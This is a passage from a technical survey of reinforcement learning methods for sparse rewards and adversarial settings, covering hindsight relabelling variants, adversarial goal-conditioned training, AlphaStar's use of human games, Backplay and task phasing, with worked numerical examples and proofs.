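These were physics simulations with no opponent. If their dynamics are deterministic, Blier and Ollivier's theorem suggests that HER had little bias to correct, so the gain may have come from something else, such as a stronger learning signal from successes. ARCHER would not help with the guard either. Doubling the reward in relabelled copies raises the estimated value of the rush from 0.33 to 0.5 and that of the safe route from 0.28 to 0.42, so the agent still rushes.

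Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, address the role of chance directly. They call the problem a survivorship bias: a relabelled copy can only have a goal that the agent reached, so the copies leave out every occasion when bad luck got in the way. Their method gives each stored step a weight

W = f(g | s, a) / [α f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) f(g | s′)].

Here f(g | s, a) is how likely the agent is to end up at goal g after taking action a in state s, and f(g | s′) is that likelihood once the next state s′ is known. The term α is the share of the sample in which the goal does not depend on what happened.

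In the ten rushes, the chance of reaching the flag is 0.2 before the guard acts, 1 if the guard errs, and 0 if it does not. Ten of the 12 attempts on the flag are originals, so α is 10/12. Each success gets a weight of 0.2/(0.167 + 0.167) = 0.6, and each failure a weight of 0.2/0.167 = 1.2. The four successes then count for 2.4 and the eight failures for 9.6, so the weighted success rate is 2.4/12, which is the correct 20 per cent.

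In practice, a neural network has to estimate f, and extreme weights make learning erratic. Schramm and colleagues therefore limited the weights, and found that a range of about 0.77 to 1.3 worked best. In the example, that would raise the weight of each success from 0.6 to 0.77 and give the agent an estimate of 24 per cent, with which it would still prefer the safe route.

The experiments compared USHER with HER in several tasks that involve chance. In a small grid, a short route led past a hazard with a 75 per cent chance of stopping the robot. The agent trained with HER took the short route, while the one trained with USHER took a longer one. In a driving task, the HER agent ran a red light and the USHER agent waited. A simulated robot throwing a ball in uncertain wind hit its target 75 per cent of the time with USHER and 55 per cent with HER. On deterministic robot-arm tasks, the two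 methods performed about equally well.

In another experiment, a wheeled robot had to find its way to a goal when an obstacle might block the shorter path. In simulation, the robot trained with HER repeatedly drove into the obstacle and succeeded about half the time. The robot trained with USHER hit it once, turned round and took the other path, and succeeded almost every time. The gap was much smaller on a physical robot, where USHER succeeded in six of ten trials and HER in four of ten, but this was too few trials to establish a difference.

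This test is the closest to the flag example, because the obstacle, like the guard, may or may not be there. But the obstacle did not learn, and if a guard improves, the estimates of f go out of date along with the rest of the buffer. The proof that USHER is unbiased also assumes that the state contains everything relevant, which an opponent may break by choosing a plan before the match and keeping it hidden. The throwing task broke this assumption too, because the wind was set at the start of each attempt and the robot could not observe it. USHER underestimated its rewards there but still did better than HER. USHER also needs about two and a half times as many network evaluations per update.

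Another way to check whether a success was luck is to try again. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) relabels failed attempts by language-model agents as successes at other tasks, then has the agent carry out the relabelled task, where the outcome can vary between runs. It uses the second run to collect more varied lessons for the agent, and reports that relabelling raised success rates on all its benchmarks. Against a guard, a second run would also be a fair test, because the goal is set before the run begins. Ten more rushes at the flag would succeed about twice, but each one would require another match.

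### Training against an adversary

*Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of an Adversary* (Purves, Liò and Cangea, 2022) combines relabelling with an adversary that acts in the same environment as the agent, and introduces two test environments. DigitFlip is a harder version of the bit-flipping task, modelled on a desk calendar with digits that turn over. The agent can either raise the current digit by one, returning to 0 after the highest value, or move to the next digit. In CLEVR-Play, the agent must steer a point to a given location in a simulated scene with movable objects.

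The agent and the adversary take turns. A random adversary makes arbitrary moves, while a competent one tries to reach the state furthest from the agent's goal. In DigitFlip, that means turning every digit as far as possible from its target value.

A competent adversary of this kind causes a problem for relabelling even if nothing happens at random. Andrychowicz and colleagues justified HER on the grounds that the goal affects the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to them. Suppose the agent in CLEVR-Play is trying to reach the left edge, and the adversary pushes it all the way to the right. HER stores this as a successful attempt to reach the right edge, in which the adversary's pushes helped. If the right edge had been the goal, the adversary would have pushed left. This too is an inference, because Purves and colleagues measured how often agents reached their goals but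 not whether the agents' estimates were too high.

They first changed how HER picks replacement goals. Plain HER picks them at random from those the agent satisfied later in the episode. Their version, error-prioritised HER or EHER, looks for the goal on which the network's current prediction is most wrong. For each candidate goal g, it calculates the prediction error

| r + γ max Q(s′, a′, g) − Q(s, a, g) |,

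where the maximum is over the next action a′, and picks the goal with the largest error. It does this half the time and picks at random otherwise. Always picking the largest error gave the worst results of the strategies they tried, probably because the agent also needs practice on easier goals. A third method, CHER, favours unfamiliar combinations of state and goal instead, and did not beat EHER in any test.

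The researchers first trained six models with each method without an adversary. On an easy version of DigitFlip, all three methods eventually succeeded nearly every time, and EHER learned fastest. On a hard version with nine digits and about 17.6 million states, two of the six HER models learned nothing. EHER learned faster than HER and its typical model did better, though the best EHER and HER models performed about equally well. In CLEVR-Play, all the methods learned the task within about 1,000 steps, so the experiment did not distinguish between them.

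Using prediction error to choose what to relabel could work poorly when an opponent is present. Networks predict rare events such as a guard's mistake badly, so EHER might relabel lucky successes more often than plain HER does. Nobody has reported testing this, and EHER did well in the trials with adversaries.

In those trials, Purves and colleagues used a training scheme called IGOAL. The agent begins against a random adversary. Then, at regular intervals, the algorithm replaces the adversary with a copy of the agent's current policy. This resembles self-play, except that the copy tries to keep the agent away from its goal. The adversary gets better at this as the agent improves.

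In the easy version of DigitFlip, agents trained with IGOAL learned faster and succeeded more often against a random adversary than agents that had trained against that adversary throughout. More surprisingly, they also outperformed agents that trained and played with no adversary. The same pattern appeared in CLEVR-Play. The description of the experiment is inconsistent about whether the comparison agents used HER or EHER, so some of the gain in the first comparison may come from the choice of goals.

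Purves and colleagues rejected two simple explanations for the second result. They ruled out the adversary having made the task easier by accident, because agents needed about twice as many steps to reach a goal in DigitFlip when it was present. They also ruled out agents having learned to counter their adversary's habits, because a random adversary has none. As a further check, they tested agents against six separately trained, competent adversaries, with one chosen at random for each episode. Agents trained with IGOAL did far better than the others, which made hardly any progress against competent adversaries.

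They conclude that the agents benefited from an adversary that grew stronger along with them. In a final experiment, they trained a second agent alongside an IGOAL agent, using the IGOAL agent's policy as the second agent's adversary. The two agents' success rates rose almost identically, so an agent does not have to play against itself to benefit. This supports their explanation, but the adversary was changing as well as improving. Training against a series of different but equally strong adversaries would show whether variety alone has the same effect.

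The adversary can undo the agent's progress, which makes these tests more relevant to competitive games than tests with wind or obstacles. However, it has no goal of its own, such as capturing a flag, and the researchers present it mainly as a stand-in for the imperfections of physical robots. Tests with an opponent that has its own goals are harder to find. *ReRoGCRL* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed work on goal-conditioned agents and found few studies of robustness to any kind of adversary. The adversary in that paper slightly distorts the agent's view of the state and the goal, and takes no actions in the game.

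### A rival that only drives exploration

HER teaches an agent to reach the places it already visits, in the hope that this will eventually help with the real goal. If the agent never goes near the enemy's base, relabelling may only teach it to reach places in its own half of the field. Competitive Experience Replay (Liu et al.) is meant to make the agent explore further. It penalises agent A for visiting the same states as its rival B, and rewards B for the overlap.

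Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal. The algorithm draws a sample in which A visited cells 1, 2 and 3 of a maze, and B visited cells 1 and 2. A's rewards for the two cells that B also visited fall from −1 to −2, while its reward for cell 3 stays at −1. B's rewards for both of its cells rise from −1 to 0. The algorithm penalises each of A's steps at most once, but it doesn't limit how much B can gain from a step. If A's sample had included cell 1 twice, B would have gained 2 points there.

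This adjustment is not potential-based, so it is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. A step at the goal normally earns A a reward of 0, but this falls to −1 if B has reached the same goal. An ordinary step that B has not matched also earns −1. Liu and colleagues do not anneal the adjustment to zero during training.

The first test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to reach a random point in a U-shaped maze or a harder S-shaped one. Two standard learning algorithms did poorly alone. Adding either HER or the competition helped, and adding both gave the highest success rates without requiring more episodes. The method worked better when B started each episode from a state that A had visited instead of the usual starting point, but this requires a simulator that can start from any state.

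Liu and colleagues then added the competition to HER on 12 tasks with a simulated robot arm or hand. It improved results wherever HER was not already performing near its maximum, most of all on difficult tasks such as turning a pen or an egg in the hand. On four maze and robot tasks, they compared it with a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching states that it predicts badly. The competition did better than curiosity, both with and without HER. They suggest this is because both learners are working on the same task.

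The competition worked best when both learners used the same amount of data for each update. Giving either one more harmed both. Liu and colleagues also found that A did better if they periodically reset B's parameters early in training, which probably explains why B ended up weaker. B's weakness does not matter when its only purpose is to make A explore, but resetting it would be a poor way to produce an opponent for A to practise against.

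## Sub-goals and starting points taken from demonstrations

Competitive Experience Replay worked better when agent B began each episode from a state that agent A had already visited. Recordings of skilled play are a richer source of starting states, since an untrained agent would rarely reach most of them. The demonstrator can be a person, a script or another trained policy. A designer can reward the learner for reaching milestones from the demonstrator's games, penalise it for straying too far from the demonstrator's usual actions, or start its training games from recorded positions. These methods all need less from the recordings than inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the demonstrator's whole reward function.

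### Human build orders as sub-goals

In the strategy game StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the game. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and takes thousands of actions in a ten-minute game. The true reward comes only at the end and is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

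An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it switches to aircraft, because it doesn't know how to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps it takes to build an air force and fight well with it. Fighting with ground units is therefore a local optimum, like guarding the flag.

Vinyals and colleagues got around this with 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 per cent. They summarised each player's strategy in a statistic called z, which contains the build order (the first 20 buildings and units the player made) and a list of the units, buildings, effects and upgrades present during the game. In training, they drew a z at random from the human games, fed it to the agent as an input, and gave the agent a pseudo-reward for following it.

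The pseudo-reward for the build order depends on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Suppose the human order begins worker, barracks, refinery, factory, and the agent builds worker, barracks, barracks, factory. Replacing the agent's second barracks with a refinery would make the sequences match, so the distance is 1. The pseudo-reward for the other part of z uses Hamming distance, the number of entries on which two lists differ. If the human game included aircraft and the agent's did not, the distance increases by 1.

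Each type of pseudo-reward is active only 25 per cent of the time. AlphaStar has a separate value estimate for each type, so its estimate of winning stays separate from its estimate of how well it will match a human game. It also plays some training games without a z, in which it can choose its own strategy, as it did against people online. Yang, Meyer and de Nijs separate bonuses from winning more completely by giving each its own policy. AlphaStar trains one network on all the rewards together, so the pseudo-rewards can still influence how it plays without a z.

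### A penalty for leaving human play

Before any reinforcement learning, the researchers train the network to imitate the recorded players. They then use this imitation policy as the agent's starting point and, throughout reinforcement learning, penalise the agent when its action probabilities differ from the imitation policy's. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One common form is

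D = Σ h(a) · log(h(a)/π(a)),

where h(a) is the probability that the imitation policy takes action *a*, π(a) is the agent's own probability, and the sum runs over all actions. Suppose human players build ground units 90 per cent of the time and aircraft 10 per cent. An agent that does the same has a D of 0. If it cuts aircraft to 1 per cent, D rises to 0.14, and at 0.1 per cent it is 0.37. In this form, the penalty grows without limit as an option disappears, so the agent has a reason to keep trying aircraft now and then, which gives it a chance to learn how to use them.

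To find out how much each use of human games contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller versions of AlphaStar on one map and one match-up:

| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

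A bot that never acts is rated 0 on this scale, and the game's own "very easy" and "elite" bots are rated 418 and 603. The researchers' rating formula differs slightly from the standard Elo formula given earlier, so the same rating gap corresponds to a different win rate.

Training freely from a policy that imitated human play added only 84 points to imitation alone. Adding the penalty gained another 380, which suggests that an agent without it soon loses much of what it learned from people. Using z added the last 140 points, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of giving the agent z as an input from the effect of rewarding the agent for following it. AlphaStar therefore provides strong evidence for the penalty but weaker evidence for the milestone rewards.

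### Starting near the end of a recorded game

*Backplay* (Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues, 2018) uses demonstrations to choose where training games start. At first, the agent starts a few steps before the end of a recorded game, where a win is close. As training continues, the starting point moves back until every game starts at the beginning.

In the earlier game of ten choices among four actions, random play won about once in a million games. If the agent starts one choice from the end, it wins one game in four. Once it has learned that choice, it can start two from the end, where only one choice is unfamiliar. Ten such stages take about 40 games, plus whatever the agent needs to learn from each win. A sub-goal reward at the halfway point only reduced the search to about two thousand games. Resnick and colleagues prove a similar exponential saving for a lone agent that walks through a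 network of connected points, under assumptions they call relatively strong.

Backplay needs a simulator that can restore any recorded state, but it doesn't need a record of the demonstrator's actions. The agent also doesn't have to copy the demonstrator. In one test, the demonstrated routes through mazes were ten steps longer than the shortest path, while the agent's routes averaged 0.37 steps longer than the shortest path.

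They also tested the method in Pommerman, a game for four players on an 11 × 11 grid. Each player starts behind walls and uses bombs to break out and eliminate the others, and the last player left wins. The agent received a reward of 1 if it won within 800 steps and −1 otherwise. Its three opponents were copies of the program that had won a Pommerman competition in June 2018, and the same program supplied the demonstrations.

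In the experiment with 100 maps, the agent started fewer than 32 steps from the end of a recorded game for the first 85 rounds of training, and from the real beginning starting in round 510. Resnick and colleagues found that moving the start back too quickly harmed learning, while moving it too slowly did not cause failure. A slower schedule is therefore safer when the right pace is unknown.

Agents that always started from the beginning learned almost nothing useful. A bomb can kill the player who laid it, so these agents learned to stop using bombs, and without bombs they could not beat competent opponents. Choosing starting points at random from the whole recording also failed. Backplay succeeded, even when it followed the player who came second in the recorded games. It still did much better than either alternative when a sub-goal reward of 0.1 was added for each item collected.

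On ten maps it had not trained on, the Backplay agent won 416 of 1,000 games, with win rates on individual maps ranging from 18 to 85 per cent. The researchers expect a copy of the demonstrator playing against three others to win about 20 per cent of games, because some are drawn, so the agent won about twice as often as its demonstrator would have. It also learned to throw bombs, a style that no earlier competitor had used. The researchers report win rates above 50 per cent on all 100 training maps, but their counts cover only 66 of them.

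The opponents in these trials did not learn and played the same way as the recorded players, so the agent practised from the kinds of position it would later face. Resnick and colleagues left self-play to future work and warned that it would need special care to avoid strategies an opponent could exploit.

### Learning from weak demonstrators

*Hybrid Learning for Multi-agent Cooperation with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Peng, Xing and Cao, 2020) used much weaker demonstrators than the Pommerman one, which had won a competition. They were two scripts that controlled marines in a simulator of StarCraft battles without coordinating them as a team. One script made each marine attack the closest enemy, and the other made each marine attack the enemy with the least health.

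In the first stage, a network called the critic learns to predict how a battle will end if every marine keeps following the script. The algorithm then takes the script's actions in a given position and revises them one marine at a time. It simulates each action available to that marine, with its teammates' actions unchanged, and keeps the one with the best predicted result. For instance, it might switch a marine to a new target because its teammates are already firing enough shots to kill the old one. The algorithm goes through the whole team seven times.

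Each marine's policy then learns to favour the revised actions, so that in battle it can act on its own observations. These policies replace the script as the demonstrator, the critic learns from their battles, and the process repeats. Because no revision lowers the predicted result, Peng and colleagues can prove that the revised actions are at least as good as the script's if the critic is accurate.

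Every trained team fought marines controlled by the script that it had not learned from. The win rates over 100 battles were:

| Own marines v enemy marines | "Closest" script | Team that learned from it | "Weakest" script | Team that learned from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 v 5 | 43% | 98% | 61% | 99% |
| 30 v 30 | 75% | 100% | 13% | 91% |
| 18 v 20 | 32% | 87% | 3% | 71% |
| 24 v 30 | 12% | 76% | 0% | 58% |

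A network that only imitated the script won about as often as the script did. Another method, which kept the learner close to the demonstrations, won 23 per cent of the 24 v 30 battles with the "closest" script. Peng and colleagues blame the constraint, since staying close to a poor demonstrator limits how much the learner can improve. AlphaStar gained a great deal from a similar constraint, but its demonstrators were good players with many different strategies.

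Even so, poor demonstrations can help. In a separate task, cars had to cross a junction without colliding. The demonstrator, which only drove forward, failed in 72 per cent of episodes. Peng and colleagues' method failed in 35 per cent without the demonstrations and 19 per cent with them.

The enemy marines followed a fixed script, and Peng and colleagues treated them as part of the environment. The critic's predictions therefore hold only for battles against that enemy. The reward was the change in both sides' health, so the learning marines did not train directly on winning.

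### Milestones that depend on the opponent

A demonstration records what worked against the opponents of its day. Suppose a StarCraft player can either build a second base early, which brings in more resources later, or build an army first. The chance of winning depends on the opponent:

| | Opponent builds up slowly | Opponent attacks early |
|---|---|---|
| **Second base first** | 70% | 20% |
| **Army first** | 50% | 60% |

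In the recorded games, one opponent in ten attacks early. Against this mix of opponents, building a second base first wins 65 per cent of games and building an army first wins 51 per cent, so good players build the base first. The designer sees this in the recordings and gives the learner a bonus of 0.3 for building a second base early, compared with 1 for a win.

The learner's new opponents attack early in 80 per cent of games. Building the base now wins only 30 per cent of games, while building the army wins 58 per cent. But the bonus raises the base's value to the learner to 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, compared with 0.58 for the army, so the learner keeps building the base and wins about half as often as it could. The base was a good milestone when the demonstrators reached it, so choosing the best recorded players, however carefully, would not have revealed the problem.

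A KL penalty does less damage in this example. Suppose the imitation policy builds the base first in 90 per cent of games, and the learner maximises its chance of winning minus 0.1 times D. The learner then builds the base first in 31 per cent of games and wins 49 per cent of all games, still 9 points below what it could achieve, because the penalty pulls it towards a plan that no longer works.

Starting from recorded positions doesn't change the reward, so a Backplay agent has no lasting incentive to build the base. But if every recording includes an early second base, the agent spends most of its training starting from positions where it already has one. When it starts from the beginning, it has to discover the other plan without help. Resnick and colleagues describe a similar problem in a maze where the demonstration leads away from the best route, and they expect Backplay to learn more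 slowly there than ordinary training.

StarCraft has many strategies that beat some opponents and lose to others. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million cycles among the agents trained together to produce AlphaStar, in which agent A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. They draw z, which includes the target build order, at random, so the agent's pseudo-reward for following a build order is the same whether or not the current opponent is about to exploit it.

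Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues conclude that stored demonstrations are a poor fit for multi-agent learning because they don't adapt as the opponents change. They object to shaping advice fixed before training for the same reason.

### Whether demonstrations add variety

A large collection of human games also contains many kinds of opponent, which may matter more than the age of any one game. In self-play, an agent meets only the strategies that it and its copies use. If the copies all stop using aircraft, the agent stops learning to defend against aircraft. Human games can keep aircraft in use, and Vinyals and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for using human data.

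AlphaStar's results partly support this argument. Reinforcement learning improved on the imitation policy by only 84 points without the penalty but by 464 with it, which is consistent with the penalty preserving useful variety during training. The penalty also did not limit the agent to the level of its demonstrators. The imitation policy ranked above 84 per cent of players on the official online ladder, and the final agent above 99.8 per cent. The agent played well on the ladder even though those games used a later version of StarCraft than the demonstrations.

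However, the opponents in the smaller-scale tests also came from human data. They included agents trained to follow 17 strategies chosen by hand, and early members of AlphaStar's training league, which had started from the imitation policy. An agent that has practised against human strategies has an advantage in such a test. This probably doesn't explain why the agent trained without human data was rated only 149, close to a bot that does nothing, but it could have inflated the gains from the penalty and from z.

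Human games did not provide all the variety AlphaStar needed, so Vinyals and colleagues also trained exploiters against the main agents and against the league as a whole. Adding these exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824, twice the gain from z. Exploiters can find a weakness that no recorded player attacked, although they too began from the imitation policy. AlphaStar played its ladder games under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it, and the tests could not show how many weaknesses remained. The researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure how well it would resist exploitation under repeated play.

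### Demonstrations and self-play in 2026

Strong agents don't always need demonstrations. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that AlphaGo, which defeated a world champion at Go, first learned from expert games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero learned without them. The 2026 Generals.io agent was also trained without the recorded games that its predecessor had used. AlphaStar's failure without human data is therefore evidence about one training method in one very large game, and a different method or a longer run might have succeeded.

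Two other projects from 2026 use demonstrations but leave most of the learning to self-play. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars with a reward of 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. They added a KL penalty for departing from a policy that imitated human drivers. The cars trained for 20 billion simulated steps, but the imitation policy learned from only 30 minutes of human driving.

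When the other road users followed recorded human trajectories, the penalty cut the rate of collisions that were the agent's fault from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent. An imitation method that used 52 days of recordings had a rate of 1.6 per cent. But the penalty also raised the share of tests in which the agent left the road from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. With only ten minutes of human data, collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent, although fewer were the agent's fault.

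This suggests that a constraint can work with far less data than AlphaStar used, if self-play teaches most of the skills. But drivers mostly want to avoid each other, and the human data helps the agent fit in with their conventions. In a zero-sum game, an opponent gains by exploiting any convention the agent follows. The recorded road users in the tests also could not react to the agent, so none of them could take advantage of its caution.

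*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that Resnick and colleagues had left open. The method starts a fixed share of self-play games from randomly chosen recorded positions and the rest from the beginning. The recorded players must control the game competently and reach a wide range of situations, but they do not need good strategies, because the agents learn through self-play how to continue from each position.

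If players have hidden information, starting training from recorded positions can change the equilibrium. Suppose a carrier at the fork cannot see where the guard is, and the guard went left in 90 per cent of the recorded games. When training starts at the fork, the guard has already chosen its side, so the carrier learns to go right and gets home 90 per cent of the time. In a full game, a guard that noticed this habit would go right and catch the carrier every time. The recorded opponents have again influenced the agent, here through the starting positions, even though the reward is only for winning.

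Lanier and colleagues address this problem by adding a marker to each player's observations that indicates whether the game started from the beginning or from a recording. The network can then learn a different strategy for each case while sharing skills, such as navigation, between them. After training, the agent plays with the marker set to indicate a normal start.

They tested the method on versions of two card games, Kuhn poker and Goofspiel, in which a player has to walk to a location on a grid to make each move. The games are small enough to calculate an agent's exploitability exactly, meaning how much a perfect opponent could gain against it. With the same amount of computing, agents that sometimes started from recorded positions were less exploitable in games where exploration was hard. Exploitability is a stricter test than win rate against fixed opponents, which is all that the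 Backplay and marine experiments measured. But the recordings were synthetic, so the experiments do not show whether recordings of human play cover enough of the important situations in a game as large as StarCraft.

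## Task phasing: from imitation to the real task

Backplay and annealing both start the agent on an easier task and then move it to the real one. In *Task Phasing*, Bajaj, Sharon and Stone (2022) turn this into a general procedure. They build the easy task from demonstrations, prove when the procedure should reach the best policy, and test it on capture the flag.

### The procedure

A number β records how far the agent has moved from the easy task (β = 0) to the real one (β = 1). The algorithm has four steps:

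1. Train the agent on the easy task.
2. Raise β by a small amount α.
3. Retrain the agent on the task for the new β, starting from the policy it already has.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β = 1.

With α = 0.05, this takes 20 rounds of retraining, which can use any standard learning algorithm. A large α brings the agent to the real task sooner, but each new task may differ too much from the last. Bajaj and colleagues found that training was most stable with larger steps early on and smaller ones as β approached 1.

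They define the tasks in two ways. Temporal phasing changes how often the learner gets to act, and reward phasing changes what it earns.

### Handing over control

In temporal phasing, the learner and the demonstrator share control of one player. At each step, the learner chooses the action with probability β, and otherwise the demonstrator does. The reward is the true sparse reward throughout. At β = 0 the learner never acts, so this easy version of the task requires no learning.

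Suppose that in the earlier game of ten choices among four actions, the demonstrator always chooses correctly and an untrained learner guesses. Each choice is then correct with probability 1 − 0.75β. At β = 0.1 the pair wins 46 per cent of its games, compared with about one in a million for the learner alone. When the learner does act, a correct choice leads to a win about half the time and a wrong one never does, so it quickly learns which actions are correct.

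Backplay teaches the final moves first. *ViBe* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, starts episodes at points throughout a recorded movement and gradually limits the starting points to its beginning. Temporal phasing starts every episode at the beginning and spreads the learner's choices over the whole game. It therefore doesn't need a simulator that can restore recorded positions, but it needs a demonstrator that can act in any position the learner reaches. If the designer has only recordings, an imitation policy trained on them can take the demonstrator's place.

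The learner also learns from the demonstrator's actions, using importance sampling to correct for the difference between their policies. If the demonstrator fires with probability 0.8 in a position where the learner would fire with probability 0.2, the algorithm gives that shot a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 when it updates the learner.

Bajaj and colleagues tried two other ways to share control. One chose who was in charge for blocks of several steps, and the other let the demonstrator act at fixed intervals. In their capture-the-flag game, neither reached β = 1 within 30,000 episodes, while choosing randomly at every step did. Under the printed formula for fixed intervals, the demonstrator acts once every βT steps, where T is the episode length. Episodes in this game last 20,480 steps, so at β = 0.1 the demonstrator would act only once every 2,048 steps. If the program followed that formula,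 the first increase in β gave the learner nearly all the control, which could explain why fixed intervals failed.

Random sharing also becomes less gradual towards the end. The learner acts for 1/(1 − β) steps in a row on average, which is 2 steps at β = 0.5 and 10 at β = 0.9. At β = 1 it acts for the whole episode and nobody corrects its mistakes. This may partly explain why smaller increases in β help near the end.

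The method is weakest when nobody can correct a mistake. Bajaj and colleagues give the example of a robot arm carrying an object. The demonstrator never opens the gripper, but a learner that is still exploring sometimes will, so it sees fewer successes as it controls more of the steps. If the learner opens the gripper on 2 per cent of the steps it controls, the probability that the arm holds the object for 100 steps is 82 per cent at β = 0.1, 37 per cent at β = 0.5 and 13 per cent at β = 1.

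### Phasing out an imitation reward

Reward phasing leaves the learner in control and changes its reward:

R = (1 − β)R_d + R_f.

Here R_f is the true reward and R_d is a dense reward for behaving like the demonstrator. The true reward has full weight from the start, whereas in the simulated sumo contests the weight on the reward for winning started at zero and grew as the reward for standing shrank.

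Bajaj and colleagues obtain R_d by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning rather than writing it by hand. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the demonstrator's actions from the learner's. The learner receives a higher reward for actions that the discriminator scores as more like the demonstrator's, which encourages imitation. As imitation improves, the discriminator has to learn subtler differences. In the experiments, the method learned from 50 demonstrations.

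A random version of reward phasing includes the full R_d with probability 1 − β and otherwise leaves it out. This gives the same average reward as reducing R_d steadily, but it did worse in the robot-arm tasks.

The two rewards also need to be of similar size. If R_d is ten times too large, then at β = 0.9 it still has the weight it should have had at β = 0, so the whole transition happens in the last tenth of the schedule. Bajaj and colleagues note that a designer can rescale R_d. *RHyVE* (2026), which studies when to switch between rewards written by a language model, confirmed on a simulated robot task that scale matters, but correcting the scale did not account for the whole benefit of training on one reward first and then switching to another.

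### When small steps are enough

The convergence lemma assumes an idealised learner that always finds the best policy within a fixed KL divergence ε of its current one. KL divergence is the measure of difference between policies that AlphaStar used. If the optimal policy changes continuously as β goes from 0 to 1, then for a small enough α the procedure reaches an optimal policy for the real task within 1/α rounds.

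Because the optimal policy changes continuously, the designer can divide the path from β = 0 to β = 1 into pieces so short that the optimal policies at the two ends of each piece differ by at most ε. A learner that has the optimal policy at one end of a piece will therefore find the optimal policy at the other end, and by repeating this it reaches β = 1.

The optimal policy need not change continuously if the demonstrator makes mistakes. Bajaj and colleagues give a counterexample with two choices, which the following numbers reproduce. At the first choice, going right earns 1 and ends the game. Going left leads to a second choice, where one action earns 0 and the other earns 2. The best plan is to go left and take the 2. The demonstrator goes right, and would take the 0 if it went left.

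In temporal phasing, a learner that goes left gets to make the second choice with probability β. Going left is therefore worth 2β, compared with 1 for going right, so the learner should go right when β is below 0.5 and left when it is above 0.5. Because the demonstrator chooses poorly on the left, the better plan has a lower expected reward until the learner has enough control to carry it out.

In reward phasing, suppose R_d gives a reward of 2 for going right, as the demonstrator does, and 0 for anything else. Going right is then worth 2(1 − β) + 1 = 3 − 2β, and going left is worth 2, so the best action again flips at β = 0.5. A smaller α does not help, because the step that crosses 0.5 always requires the agent to reverse its choice completely. Bajaj and colleagues write that, in the worst case, retraining is then as hard as learning from scratch.

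Their remedy is to reward the agent for keeping its policy somewhat random. The measure of randomness is entropy, which for two actions is highest when each has probability one half. With an entropy bonus of weight w, the best policy takes each action with probability proportional to e^(v/w), where v is what the action is worth, counting later bonuses. As the values of left and right cross, the probabilities now change smoothly. In the reward-phasing example, the agent should go left this often:

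| β | No entropy bonus | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 12% | 48% |
| 0.5 | either is best | 50% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 88% | 58% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 76% |

A large bonus makes the change very gradual but leaves the agent too random at the end. With w = 1, the agent averages a true reward of about 1.57 on the real task, out of a possible 2. With w = 0.1, it loses almost no reward at the end, but most of the change happens within a narrow range of β, so the steps there have to be small.

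The experiments mostly used a weight of 0.005. At that weight, a single step of 0.015 in β, the initial step size in reward phasing for the robot arms, could take the agent in this example from going left 5 per cent of the time to 95 per cent. The comparison is rough because the learning algorithm applies its bonus to rescaled estimates, but it suggests that the bonus did not smooth every switch. This fits with the appendix, where Bajaj and colleagues attribute a long, unstable stretch of training in the capture-the-flag game, between β = 0.5 and β = 0.7, to a break in the continuity that the lemma requires.

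### Why the true return should not fall

For reward phasing, Bajaj and colleagues also prove that if the agent finds an optimal policy at every β, its expected true return never falls as β rises. This result does not depend on continuity.

Write J_d(π) for the expected return of policy π from the imitation reward, and J_f(π) for its expected true return. Let π be optimal at β and π′ be optimal at a larger value β′. Since each policy is at least as good as the other at its own value,

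(1 − β)J_d(π) + J_f(π) ≥ (1 − β)J_d(π′) + J_f(π′),

(1 − β′)J_d(π′) + J_f(π′) ≥ (1 − β′)J_d(π) + J_f(π).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the true returns and leaves

(β′ − β)[J_d(π) − J_d(π′)] ≥ 0.

As β′ is larger than β, the later policy cannot earn more imitation reward than the earlier one. The second inequality rearranges to

J_f(π′) − J_f(π) ≥ (1 − β′)[J_d(π) − J_d(π′)] ≥ 0,

so the later policy has at least as high a true return. Bajaj and colleagues reach the same conclusion by contradiction, treating the two possible orders of J_d(π) and J_d(π′) separately.

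The proof doesn't require R_d to come from demonstrations, so it also covers a hand-written bonus. In the two-route example, a bonus of 1 for reaching the flag made the agent take the direct route, where it won 20 per cent of its matches. If the designer multiplies that bonus by 1 − β, the agent should switch at β = 0.5 to the flank, where it wins 40 per cent, and never switch back.

The theorem's main assumption is that the agent finds an exact optimum in every round. An agent that guards its flag because its first attacks fail has not found one, so the theorem does not rule out that it will keep guarding all the way to β = 1. Bajaj and colleagues warn similarly about an imitation reward that favours guarding. In their reward-phasing experiments, they moved on after 200 episodes whether or not the agent had finished learning.

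The theorem also gives no minimum for the improvement. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the agent will never do worse than the demonstrator on average, if it does as well as the demonstrator at β = 0. If the imitation reward doesn't accurately reflect the demonstrations, the agent could start below that level. Finally, J_d and J_f must stay the same in every round, so the environment, including any opponent, must not change.

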